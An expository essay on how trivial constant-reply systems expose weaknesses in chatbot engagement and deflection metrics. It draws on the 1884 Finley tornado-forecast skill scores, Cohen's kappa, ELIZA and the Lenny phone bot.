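# Testing engagement and deflection metrics with trivial systems

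## What engagement and deflection metrics count, and what a trivial system shows about them

Companies that run chatbots and AI assistants tend to judge them by numbers their software already logs. An engagement metric counts use, such as turns per session, minutes spent or return visits. A deflection rate is the share of customer contacts that never reach a human agent. Deflection reporting has spread quickly. *Demystifying chatbot containment rates with analytics*, an article from Calabrio, which sells chatbot analytics, cites Salesforce figures in which 36% of companies reported on deflection in 2018 and 67% in 2022. Both kinds of metric can be calculated without checking the intended outcome, which is what the operator or the user wants to happen, such as a solved problem.

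One way to test an engagement or deflection metric is to work out how a trivial system would score on it. A trivial system, or degenerate policy, is one whose output does not depend on what the user asks. For example, it might send everybody the same reply. If such a system scores well, a high score on the metric is not evidence that anybody got help.

Suppose a thousand customers write to a company's support bot. The bot solves the problems of 500 and passes 300 to human staff, and the other 200 give up. Seven hundred people never reached a human, so the deflection rate is 70%. The resolution rate, the share of contacts in which the bot solved the customer's problem, is 50%. The company then replaces the bot with one that answers every message with "Please see our help pages" and offers no route to a human. Nobody can reach the staff, so deflection rises to 100%. If 50 of the thousand customers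 find their answer in the help pages, the resolution rate falls to 5%. The true loss is probably larger than that fall, since staff will have helped many of the 300 people the first bot passed to them.

The help-pages bot also looks better on cost. Microsoft's *Deflection overview*, a guide for people who build support agents, puts a call with a human representative at around $5 to $10 and a bot session that resolves a request at about 50 cents. At $5 a call, a thousand customers cost $5,000 with no bot. With the useful bot they cost $2,000, of which $500 is for its sessions and $1,500 is for the 300 calls. The help-pages bot costs $500 and appears to save $4,500, but Microsoft's 50-cent figure is for sessions that resolve a request, and 950 of this bot's sessions did not.

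A second invented example concerns engagement, measured in turns per session, where a turn is one message and its reply. An assistant's users average four turns per session. The company replaces the assistant with a bot that always replies "Can you tell me more?" Users explain, rephrase and add detail, then quit without an answer after an average of eight turns, double the original figure.

Both examples depend on how a metric treats a user who leaves. If someone closes the window after two messages, an engagement metric counts this as a failure because it lowers the average, while a deflection rate counts it as a success as long as no human agent had joined. The log records that the user left, but not whether they got what they came for, gave up, or were interrupted. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016), which describes how Microsoft's search engine Bing chooses its metrics, uses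 the term "good abandonment" for the first of these cases in search, where the user reads the answer on the results page and leaves without clicking on anything.

### The formulas, and the terms that ignore the outcome

Written as formulas, the common metrics differ mostly in what they leave out.

| Metric | Formula | What the formula leaves out | Invented scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per session | turns ÷ sessions | why the user kept writing | ordinary assistant 4, "Can you tell me more?" bot 8 |
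| Deflection rate | (contacts − contacts that reach a human) ÷ contacts | what became of the people who reached nobody | useful bot 70%, help-pages bot 100% |
| Containment rate | (bot sessions − sessions that end in a transfer to a human) ÷ bot sessions | the same, and everyone who avoided the bot | useful bot 70%, help-pages bot 100% |
| Resolution rate | contacts with the problem solved ÷ contacts | nothing, if someone establishes "solved" properly | useful bot 50%, help-pages bot 5% |
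| Repeat-contact rate | customers who return about the same problem within a fixed number of days ÷ customers | people who gave up for good | depends on how persistent the customers are |

Only the numerator of a deflection rate could reflect a conversation's outcome, and it counts something that did not happen. Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, defines a conversation as deflected if it does not end in a transfer to a human. This includes conversations that end with the default reply, the message a bot sends when it has not understood. A working bot may therefore already contain a small trivial system, the default reply, whose output counts towards the score. Zendesk also lists a stricter measure that excludes these conversations, but warns that even this one can include visitors who dropped off or were unhappy with the result.

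Other definitions mention the outcome but leave it out of the calculation. Workato's *AgentX Support*, the documentation for another support bot, describes a "self service rate" as the percentage of conversations resolved without handover to an agent, but computes it as conversations without handover divided by all conversations, whether or not they were resolved. Calabrio's article defines a contained interaction as one in which the user resolves the issue, but notes that in practice containment also includes customers who abandon the chat, get stuck in a loop of misunderstanding, or complete the bot's script and then phone for help.

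Deflection is also defined inconsistently. Salesforce's *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores*, a training unit, defines deflection as the share of sessions that ended without escalation and escalation as the share that escalated, so the two should add up to 100%. In its worked example, a fictional resort, deflection is 38% and escalation is 42%, which total 80%. Adding the 27% abandonment rate brings the total to 107%. Microsoft's guide says that each organisation defines deflection differently, and that some count abandoned sessions while others look only at escalations. For the help-pages bot, that choice could lower the rate from 100% to 5%, but only if the log shows whether a customer gave up or was satisfied, which it usually cannot.

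Containment and deflection have different denominators, though companies often use the names interchangeably. Containment covers only sessions that began with the automated system. Decagon, which sells AI support agents, defines deflection in *Deflection rate* as a share of all attempts to get help, from a help-centre search to a submitted ticket. If another thousand customers in the invented example phone instead of using the useful bot, containment stays at 70% while deflection falls to 35%. A company can therefore improve its published figure by changing which customers it counts, without changing the bot.

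Resolution rate sounds like the right metric, but it depends on who decides that a problem is solved. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building such agents, the bot can close by asking "Did that answer your question?" The session counts as resolved if the user says yes or doesn't answer. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* separates these cases as "resolved confirmed" and "resolved implied". For agents that run on generative AI, a session becomes "resolved implied" when it times out and no plan is waiting for the user's input. If the help-pages bot asked this closing question and half of its 950 disappointed customers left without answering, its recorded resolution rate would be 52.5%, even though it solved only 5% of the problems.

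Some vendors use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers of other systems, to make the decision. Zendesk has one read the conversation and check whether the bot satisfied the request. The "goal success rate" in *AI agent metrics* from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, comes from a language model that examines the record of each session to check whether the agent achieved the customer's goal, produced an accurate result, covered the whole request and used suitable tools. This puts the outcome back into the numerator, at least as far as a transcript can show it. If a customer tries the recommended fix the next morning and it does not work, the transcript will not include that failure.

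The repeat-contact rate counts some of those customers, because they come back. Companies usually use the opposite measure, first-contact resolution, which Microsoft's *Agent business value metrics reference* defines as the share of cases resolved on the first interaction with no return contact within seven days. The help-pages bot would probably score badly on this measure, but the score would still overstate its performance, because customers who switch to a competitor don't return either.

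A high value on an engagement metric can be good or bad. Google Cloud's *Virtual agent platform* reports average turns per session, but long sessions may come from interest or from confusion. In search, Dmitriev and Wu found that better results usually meant fewer queries per session, because people did not have to reformulate. Microsoft's engagement rate counts a session as engaged if it triggered any of several things, including the fallback, so a session counts even when the bot failed to match the request. Salesforce uses the same name for the share of sessions in which the user received a reply tied to an action by the agent. Microsoft also counts a user as "routine" if they were active on four or more days in any four weeks, and a person whose problem remains unsolved may well qualify.

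### A/B tests and validity

Many technology companies would choose between two bots with an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. As Dmitriev and Wu explain, random assignment spreads outside influences such as the season evenly over both groups, so any remaining difference in a metric must come from the change to the product. If a company ran this test with a thousand customers per bot, deflection might be 70% for the useful bot and 100% for the help-pages bot. That gap is about twenty standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The experiment would show that the help-pages bot caused the rise in deflection, but it would not test whether customers got more help.

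*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about trials that measure whether AI improves people's work. If the outcome measure is weak, a trial may show that scores rose with AI but provide no evidence that people became more capable. The guidelines describe speed and token counts as tempting but weak measures, and note that an AI can raise scores just by producing fluent or wordy text.

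The missing step concerns validity, which the chapter *Validity* in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Under this definition, one evaluates the interpretation rather than the test itself. The deflection rate has at least two interpretations. It is valid almost by definition as a count of contacts that human staff did not have to take, which a manager needs when drawing up next month's staff rota, but it needs evidence as a measure of how many customers the bot helped. Microsoft's guide uses both interpretations on one page, defining deflection as the number of items a team avoids having to deal with and then giving better customer experience as the first benefit of raising it. The help-pages bot is a counterexample only to the interpretation of deflection as a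 measure of customers helped.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises two main ways an interpretation of test scores can fail, as named by Samuel Messick, a psychologist who did much to unify the theory of validity. A test may leave out part of what it is supposed to measure, or its scores may depend on something else. When that something else makes the test easier for people who lack the skill, Messick called this "construct-irrelevant easiness" (a construct is the attribute the test is meant to measure). Deflection has both flaws, because it omits whether the problem was solved and rewards making humans hard to reach. A trivial system more or less serves to detect the second flaw, since it has none of the skill and can score only through the easiness.

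Even researchers who build benchmarks often give no evidence that the benchmarks are valid. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and some of that evidence was only the designers' suggestion that their design better captured users' intentions. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

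### The logic of the test

The argument from a trivial system runs as follows.

1. Someone claims that a bot's score on a metric shows that the bot helps people by responding to what they ask.
2. A tester builds a system that cannot respond to what people ask, because its output is the same whatever they write.
3. The tester scores this system on the same metric, with the same kind of users.
4. If it does as well as the real bot or better, then a score that high can arise without any use of the input.
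5. The real bot's score, taken alone, therefore does not support the claim.

A bot may still be good even if we can't tell from its deflection rate. In the invented example, the useful bot solves 500 problems, but we can't infer this from its 70% deflection rate.

Companies are unlikely to deploy a bot with one sentence, and among the bots they actually build, the ones with high deflection might also solve the most problems. Deflection would then be a usable guide in practice. This may be true for some companies, but somebody has to check it by measuring resolution separately on a range of real bots, and the evidence for the correlation would come from that study. The case for relying on deflection is also weaker the more a real bot behaves like the trivial one, for example by falling back on its default reply or burying the option to reach a person.

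Step 2 also needs care, because a tie between a trivial system and a real one has two possible explanations. Either the metric doesn't measure the intended outcome, or the task didn't require reading the question. For example, if a broadband network is down and everyone is writing about it, a bot that tells every customer "We know about the outage and expect to fix it by six" may solve most of their problems, and an elaborate bot with the same score has added nothing. Only a separate measure of the intended outcome can distinguish the two explanations. In the help-pages example, the 5% resolution rate shows that the problem is the metric.

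The best score that any trivial system gets on a metric is the metric's floor score, and only the part of a real system's score above the floor can be credited to its use of the input. A skill score turns this into a number, on a scale where the floor is zero and perfection is one:

skill = (score − floor) ÷ (perfect score − floor)

Meteorologists developed corrections of this kind after a dispute over tornado forecasts made in 1884. With the help-pages bot as the floor, the useful bot's resolution rate gives a skill score of (50 − 5) ÷ (100 − 5), or about 0.47. For deflection, the floor is 100%, which is also the perfect score, so the denominator is zero and no skill score exists. A bot's deflection rate alone is therefore no evidence of its helpfulness. Turns per session has no perfect score, so the formula can't be applied to it. The floor is also only the best score among the trivial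 systems someone has tried, so a tester who stops after one weak constant reply will set it too low and overstate the real system's skill.

Beating the floor is necessary but not sufficient for a score to count as evidence of help that depends on the question. Dmitriev and Wu give the example of a search engine that might count a query as successful if it leads to a long click, meaning that the user clicks on a result and stays on that page for more than 30 seconds. A trivial search engine that returned the same ten links for every query would presumably score very badly, since few people would find anything worth half a minute, and any real search engine would easily beat it. Yet the metric goes wrong on a query such as "time in Rome Italy". If the engine starts printing the time at the top of the results page, users read it and leave, so long clicks fall even though the engine has improved.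 A team with long clicks as its goal would have a reason to remove the answer. A score above the floor shows that the system makes some use of what people ask, but not whether that use is a good one. This is part of why companies add a counter-metric, a second measure that gets worse when someone raises the first without achieving the intended outcome.

### Metrics that were never valid, and metrics that stop being valid

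People often explain a bad metric by citing Goodhart's law, usually in the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article about audits of British universities; McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin. The original law is older and narrower. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), by the economist Charles Goodhart, traces it to a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney. In the early 1970s, central banks had begun to set money supply targets to control inflation. Each country picked the measure of money that had until then tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics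 "will tend to collapse" when the authorities use it for control. He describes this as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The account gives two mechanisms. People subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities that set the target want to announce success, so they may change their own behaviour too, or ignore manipulation of the figure that they notice. The second mechanism gets less attention, though it seems at least as relevant to a company that has told its investors about its deflection rate.

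Goodhart's law describes a relationship that held and then broke. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen, and it too starts from a metric that can improve a system until people optimise it so hard that going further is useless or harmful. Deflection does not fit that description because it was never a valid measure of help. The help-pages bot scores 100% on its first day, without a bonus scheme, a clever team or any history of pressure to raise the score.

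In a third invented case, a support bot asks "Did that answer your question?" only after it has worked through a full answer, and an audit finds that nine in ten customers who leave in silence at that point had their problem solved. Silence is then decent evidence of success. The company makes the resolution rate a target, and the team finds that the rate goes up if the bot asks the question earlier. Before long the bot asks after every reply. The silent customers now include everyone who lost patience, and a new audit finds that only four in ten of them had their problem solved. This time Goodhart's law is the right diagnosis, because the formula stayed the same while targeting the rate made silence weaker evidence of success.

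The two faults need different remedies. A metric that was never valid needs replacing, because removing the target won't make it valid. A metric that was valid before it became a target may still be useful if someone keeps checking it against the outcome, since an audit only describes behaviour at the time it was done. A trivial system directly exposes the first fault but can only warn of the second. It can do so before anyone sets a target. A tester who had tried a bot that sends one fixed reply and then the closing question would have seen how easily silence could be counted as success.

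## Tornado forecasts and the invention of skill scores, 1884 to the 1990s

From March to May 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, experimented with forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day he studied the latest weather maps and judged whether conditions in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States would be favourable for tornadoes over the next eight hours (sixteen for some of the May forecasts). He published the results in July, counting "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none. Murphy (1996) pools these results in one table in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the dispute that followed.

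| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's measure was the share of forecasts that came true: (28 + 2,680) ÷ 2,803, or 96.6%.

Two months later Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, replied in the same journal. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints the passage. Gilbert thought the experiment showed progress, but noted that anybody could match or beat the published percentages "without any study of the meteorological record" by always predicting no tornado everywhere. That forecast would be wrong 51 times and right 2,752 times, an accuracy of 98.2%. This constant forecast is a trivial system, so its accuracy serves as a floor score, and Finley's forecasts scored below it.

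The gap comes from the 100 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado, since his forecasts match the constant forecast on all the others. Finley was right on 28 of the 100, and the constant forecast was right on the other 72. On this measure, a forecaster beats "no tornado" only if more than half of their tornado forecasts come true. Finley did this in his eight-hour forecasts for May, when eight of his ten tornado forecasts were right. His eight-hour forecasts for that month scored 98.6% overall, against 97.5% for the constant forecast.

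Finley's forecasts had real skill, so the measure was at fault when a constant forecast outscored them. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, a comparison that the climatologist Wladimir Köppen made in 1893. In *Equitability revisited*, Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) put the probability of doing as well by guessing, with the same number of tornado forecasts, at 6 in 10<sup>29</sup>.

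### Two corrections for chance

Gilbert began by leaving out the 2,680 easy successes. Of the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, he was right on 28, or 0.228. Gilbert didn't consider this a fair measure either, because the ratio depends on how common the event is. (For the "no tornado" forecasts the same formula gives 0.966.) He therefore also subtracted the successes that luck alone would produce. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, so 100 tornado forecasts scattered at random would hit about 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803 = 1.82 of them. Taking these lucky hits off both the top and the bottom gives

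Gilbert's score = (28 − 1.82) ÷ (123 − 1.82) = 0.216

Gilbert attributed the surplus over chance to "skill in inference", and meteorologists still use the word "skill" for performance relative to a simple baseline.

In November the philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce published a different correction in *Science*. Peirce imagined a forecaster who consults an infallible source on some fraction *i* of occasions and guesses on the rest, and asked what value of *i* would produce Finley's table. Suppose the guesses are "tornado" with probability *g*. The forecaster then catches a share *i* + (1 − *i*)*g* of the tornadoes (the hit rate), and gives a false alarm on a share (1 − *i*)*g* of the occasions without one (the false-alarm rate). Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate leaves *i*:

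Peirce's score = 28 ÷ 51 − 72 ÷ 2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

A constant forecast scores zero on both Gilbert's and Peirce's measures. Forecasting "no tornado" every time produces no hits, no false alarms and 51 misses. The number of hits expected by chance is also zero, so Gilbert's score is (0 − 0) ÷ (51 − 0) = 0, and Peirce's is 0 ÷ 51 − 0 ÷ 2,752 = 0. Forecasting "tornado" every time produces 51 hits and 2,752 false alarms. The number of hits expected by chance is 2,803 × 51 ÷ 2,803 = 51, so the top of Gilbert's fraction is again zero, and Peirce's score is 1 − 1 = 0. The first forecast is correct 98.2% of the time and the second 1.8%, although neither shows any skill.

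### Why the same forecasts earn 0.216 and 0.523

When written out in full, Gilbert's and Peirce's scores have the same numerator, which is the product of the two counts of correct forecasts minus the product of the two counts of errors, or 28 × 2,680 − 72 × 23 = 73,384. Gilbert's score divides this by 339,669 and Peirce's by 140,352.

The two scores differ mostly in how they treat false alarms. Peirce divides Finley's 72 false alarms by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so they lower the score by less than 0.03. Gilbert includes them in a denominator of about 121. If Finley had made the same 28 hits with no false alarms, Peirce's score would rise only from 0.523 to 0.549, while Gilbert's would rise from 0.216 to 0.544. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from the Australian weather research centre, notes that when events are rare, Peirce's score approaches the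 hit rate.

Each formula therefore implies a trade-off between misses and false alarms. On Peirce's score, turning one miss into a hit makes up for 54 extra false alarms (2,752 ÷ 51). On Gilbert's, starting from Finley's numbers, it makes up for about four. Neither ratio is based on what a warning is worth to people in the path of a tornado. A writer named Nichols came close to this point in 1890, arguing that a warning is justified at a lower probability when the benefit of a correct one is larger relative to the harm of a wrong one. People may reasonably prefer Gilbert's score if they have to close a factory at every alarm, or Peirce's if they only have to go down to a storm cellar.

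M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, added a third score early in 1885, on which Finley earned 0.142. He wrote that for three or more kinds of event, "no single numerical expression can be a proper solution". A set of 154 forecasts from Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts, published in 1889, shows the difficulty. The forecasters predicted fair weather 99 times, and on six of those occasions it turned out cloudy and on five it snowed. To give the forecasts a single score, someone has to decide how much worse the snow was than the cloud, and the counts don't determine that. Murphy reports that every later solution relies on simplifying assumptions, restrictive conditions or arbitrary weights. Meteorologists still build such scores. *A New Equitable Score Suitable for Verifying Precipitation in NWP* offers one for dry weather, light rain and heavy rain.

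Doolittle returned to the subject in 1888 and adjusted Finley's own measure, the share of correct forecasts, to remove the effect of chance. He then rejected the adjusted score as having no scientific value, because an average over easy and hard forecasts was meaningless to begin with. Removing chance from such averages, he wrote, "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". This seems too harsh, since the score at least gives constant forecasts a zero, but he was right that correcting for chance doesn't make a measure relevant.

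### Cohen's kappa

Doolittle's discarded formula has had a long career under other names. Meteorologists know it as the Heidke skill score, after a paper of 1926. In psychology and medicine the same arithmetic measures how far two people agree when they sort the same cases into categories. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* gives an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects although their ratings are statistically independent, so that chance accounts for all of the agreement. Jacob Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

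kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If Finley is one rater and the weather is the other, observed agreement is 0.966. To get the chance agreement, multiply the two raters' shares of "tornado", do the same for "no tornado", and add the products:

(100 × 51 + 2,703 × 2,752) ÷ 2,803² = 0.947

Kappa is then 0.355, the same value Doolittle calculated 72 years before Cohen's paper. If a rater always gives the same answer, observed and expected agreement are equal, so kappa is zero.

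Kappa is estimated from a sample, so it needs an error margin. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, showed that the formulas published until then for this margin were wrong, and apparently made it too wide. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, review the many later extensions of kappa.

### Equitability

Meteorologists also kept reinventing the scores of the 1880s. According to Murphy, Gilbert's simpler ratio (the 0.228) reappeared as the "threat score" in 1949 and the "critical success index" in 1975, and Peirce's score reappeared as the "true skill statistic" in 1987. The original papers were hard to obtain. NSSL (1997), a bibliography from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, lists them among papers missing from the laboratory's library.

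With so many scores in use, somebody needed a way to judge the scores themselves. In 1992 Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, proposed a property they called equitability. Hogan and colleagues state its two requirements:

1. All random forecasting systems, including those that always issue the same forecast, have the same expected score, which is usually zero.
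2. The score is a weighted sum of the four cells of the table, with weights that may depend on how common the event is but not otherwise on the cells.

Without the first requirement, a score can rank a skilled forecaster below a guesser. Suppose a score gives one guesser 0.1 on average and another 0.4, just because the second says "yes" more often. A forecaster with some skill who says "yes" as rarely as the first guesser might score 0.3, and would do better to ignore the weather maps and guess "yes" as often as the second guesser. Finley was in this position when the measure was the share of forecasts that were correct.

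Only Peirce's score, or a rescaled version of it, meets both requirements. Hogan and colleagues see no strong reason for the second and would drop it, which would allow the Heidke score and therefore kappa's formula for two categories. Gilbert's score would still fail, even though weather services have used it for years under the name "equitable threat score". If two of four days have tornadoes and a guesser picks two days at random, both picks are right with probability 1/6, one is right with probability 4/6, and neither is right with probability 1/6. Gilbert's score for these results is 1, 0 and −1/3, which averages 1/9, so the guesser appears to have a little skill. Peirce's score is 1, 0 and −1, which averages zero. The guesser's average under Gilbert's score falls below 0.01 after about 30 forecasts and is about 0.0001 with Finley's 2,803, but the error could still mislead someone who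 judges a system on a dozen cases.

Probability forecasts are harder to score equitably. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a tornado, 0 for none), so lower is better. On Finley's 2,803 occasions, always saying 50% would score 0.25, always saying 0% would score 0.0182, and always saying 1.8%, the actual frequency, would score 0.0179. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) proved that no score that averages over separate forecasts can remove such differences without ceasing to be "proper", which is a more valuable property. A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by stating what they really believe. A forecaster who knows only that tornadoes occur 1.8% of the time must therefore expect to do better by saying 1.8% than by saying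 50%, whereas an equitable score would treat these two constant forecasts the same.

Jolliffe and Stephenson would keep propriety. They suggest, in effect, judging whether a forecaster has skill by comparing the forecaster's score with the floor score. This comparison is possible even for measures that no formula can make equitable.

### Rare events

Several of these scores fall as the event gets rarer, even if the forecaster gets no worse. Suppose Finley had kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate over ten times as many occasions, 28,030, but still with 51 tornadoes. He would have 28 hits and about 732 false alarms, and Gilbert's score would fall from 0.216 to 0.034. Peirce's score would stay at 0.523 because the example holds both rates fixed, but Hogan and colleagues report that in large sets of real forecasts it also falls towards zero as events become rarer. A low score may therefore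 reflect the rarity of the event more than the forecaster's lack of skill.

One reply was to use logarithms, as in the "extreme dependency score" of 2008, which remains informative for very rare events. But a guesser can raise this score by forecasting the event more often, so its designers restricted it to forecasters who predict the event about as often as it happens. A symmetric version from 2009 removes that restriction but needs a lot of data. If an event occurs 2% of the time, a guesser's expected score after 1,000 forecasts is around −0.5 instead of zero, and it comes within 0.01 of zero only after about 25,000. Hogan and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, having enough data for a guesser to get ten hits by luck, whereas Finley's table has enough for fewer than two.

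They propose fixing this by converting such a measure into a skill score, with the result expected from guessing as the baseline. For Finley's forecasts, this raises the symmetric score from 0.593 to 0.646.

Other objections apply to skill scores whether or not the event is rare. Fowler, Bullock and Brown, in *Transformed Skill Scores*, call them inherently problematic because they reduce a problem with several dimensions to one, though they don't expect anyone to stop using them. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* adds that a perfect score is often unattainable because forecasters can't control part of the uncertainty in a forecast. The usual answer is to publish the whole table beside the score, as Köppen recommended in 1893. His table for Finley, with 28% against 0.9%, is still probably the quickest way to see how good the forecasts were.

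### The record of what happened

All of these corrections use the columns of Finley's table as well as its rows, so they depend on knowing where tornadoes occurred. Finley relied on reports of funnel-shaped clouds from more than 800 stations. He admitted that these were too few to cover the districts and that reports were still missing when he wrote. If ten of his 72 false alarms were tornadoes that nobody reported, Gilbert's score should be 0.296 instead of 0.216, and Peirce's 0.600 instead of 0.523.

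In 1887 Hazen raised the same worry in *Verification of Tornado Predictions*. He added that observers may disagree about what they saw, because there is no sharp line between tornadoes and other destructive storms. A tornado five miles outside the predicted district also counted twice against the forecaster, as a false alarm in one district and a miss in the next. For June 1885 Hazen counted 8 successes, 32 false alarms and 13 misses, a score of 15% by Gilbert's simpler ratio. When he gave partial credit for near misses and included other destructive storms at a lower weight, the same forecasts scored 49%.

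CAWCR observes that forecasters mostly ignore errors in the observations, which is often acceptable because these can be much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. A deflection log has no observations at all, so it gives the rows of the table (what was forecast) without the columns (what happened). Suppose we treat every conversation that a support bot closes without a human as a forecast that the customer's problem is solved. For the useful bot in the earlier example, the log then contains 700 forecasts of "solved" and 300 of "not solved", much as Finley's notes would have contained 100 forecasts of a tornado and 2,703 of none if nobody had reported the weather. Nobody could use those two totals to calculate a hit rate, a false-alarm rate or the number of successes due to luck. An engagement log lacks even the forecasts, because a session of eight turns doesn't predict any outcome.

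## Scripted programs that kept people talking, 1966 to 2017

ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, closely resembles the invented bot that always replies "Can you tell me more?" Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966) that the program scans each message for keywords, and the highest-ranked keyword it finds determines the reply. One rule splits the message into pieces, and a second puts some of the pieces into a stock sentence. Given "I am very unhappy these days", the first rule separates "I am" from the rest, and the second produces "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The program would treat any other words after "I am" the same way, whatever they meant.

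Other replies use less of the message. If "what", "how" or "when" is the top keyword, the program may print "Why do you ask" or "Is that an important question", whatever the user asked. If a message contains no keyword, the program usually prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or "I see". Occasionally it instead prints a stored sentence beginning "Earlier you said your", which uses an old message.

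ELIZA is only nearly trivial, because many of its replies reuse the user's words. With an empty keyword list, it would be fully trivial, printing "Please go on" and a few similar remarks in rotation.

Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and people wanted to be alone with it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper has no figures on how long users kept typing.

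Weizenbaum did not think that keeping a conversation going showed understanding. For him, the crucial test was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what someone said, and ELIZA discarded nearly everything it received. One of the program's main objectives was to hide its lack of understanding, whereas a useful program would need to reveal it so that the user could explain. A program that hides it would probably score better on an engagement metric, since users who find out that a program doesn't understand them have a reason to stop. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum added that the purpose of a conversation determines how much understanding is enough.

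### Lenny

Lenny is a phone bot that sounds like an old man who is hard of hearing. People who get a call from a telemarketer or scammer can transfer it to Lenny. Sahin, Relieu and Francillon (2017), in *Using chatbots against voice spam*, studied one popular installation with an estimated 500 users.

The bot consists of 16 recordings and a script that detects silence. The first recording is "Hello, this is Lenny." Each time the caller speaks and then falls silent for 1.55 seconds, the script plays the next recording. After the sixteenth, it loops through the last 12 for as long as the caller stays on the line. If the caller doesn't respond within seven seconds, the script plays "Hello?" until they do. Unlike ELIZA, Lenny is a trivial system in the strict sense, because it has no speech recognition and callers affect when a recording plays but not which one comes next.

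In November 2016 the operator's YouTube channel held 487 calls, averaging 9 minutes 43 seconds. Sahin and colleagues selected 200 at random, preserving the spread of lengths and including some outliers such as a one-hour call, and paid a transcription service to write them out. Telemarketers made 127 of these calls, scammers 59 and fundraisers 14. The average caller heard 27 recordings: all 16 once, then 11 of the 12 in the loop again.

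Only 11 of the 200 callers (about 5%) said they were talking to a recording or an automated system. More probably realised, because a caller who worked it out and hung up without comment would not be counted. Five others noticed the repetition and said something was wrong, seven thought Lenny had dementia or tried to contact his nurse, and four asked if he was playing a prank. These groups may overlap, so at most 27 callers voiced any such suspicion, although 72% of the calls lasted long enough for the script to repeat.

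The public recordings are not a representative sample, because the operator chose them subjectively, by criteria that changed over three years. Sahin and colleagues also obtained the server's log of 19,402 calls over 18 months, and 78% of those lasted under two minutes. Forwarding faults caused many of the short calls. More often, an automatic dialler had placed the call and never connected a human agent, or the caller had dropped it. The researchers did not have recordings of all these calls, so they could not count how many had each cause. They assumed that the calls over two minutes were real conversations.

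| Calls | Number | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Public recordings | 487 | 9 min 43 s |
| Transcribed sample | 200 | 10 min 13 s |
| Logged calls over two minutes | 4,094 | 5.6 min |
| All logged calls | 19,402 | between 1.2 and 2.8 min |

The last average is calculated from the others, and it is a range because each short call could have lasted anything up to two minutes. It understates how long Lenny keeps a live caller talking, since many of those short calls had nobody on the line. The 5.6 minutes overstates it, because leaving out every short call also leaves out the people who gave up on Lenny quickly. The true figure is probably between the two, and well below the 9 minutes 43 seconds of the public recordings.

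### Why the fixed lines fit

Sahin and colleagues explain Lenny's success using conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that studies recorded talk turn by turn. Much conversation comes in pairs, such as a question and an answer, or an offer and an acceptance. Once one person says the first half, both expect the second half next.

Lenny's opening lines fit into such pairs. In the second recording, he complains that he can't hear well. Callers tend to respond by repeating part of what they said, often as a yes-or-no question, and the third recording is "yes". In one call, a telemarketer named Brianna asks whether she has reached the person responsible for the electric bill. She repeats the question after the complaint, takes the "yes" as her answer and moves on to the reason for her call. The fourth recording is a more enthusiastic yes, which sounds like permission to say more. The fifth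 adds a question that makes sense only after the caller has explained why they called, which most have done by then.

The callers' own scripts also help keep the calls going, because telemarketers ask questions that invite a "yes" and have little interest in anything else the other person might say. In later recordings, Lenny tells stories about his family or asks the caller to repeat things, which makes it hard to get through a sales script. His voice and hesitations suggest old age, which gives callers an explanation for replies that don't fit. The seven who suspected dementia had noticed that something was wrong and blamed Lenny's health. Weizenbaum described the same tendency in 1966, noting that people may invent a more complicated reason for a puzzling reply.

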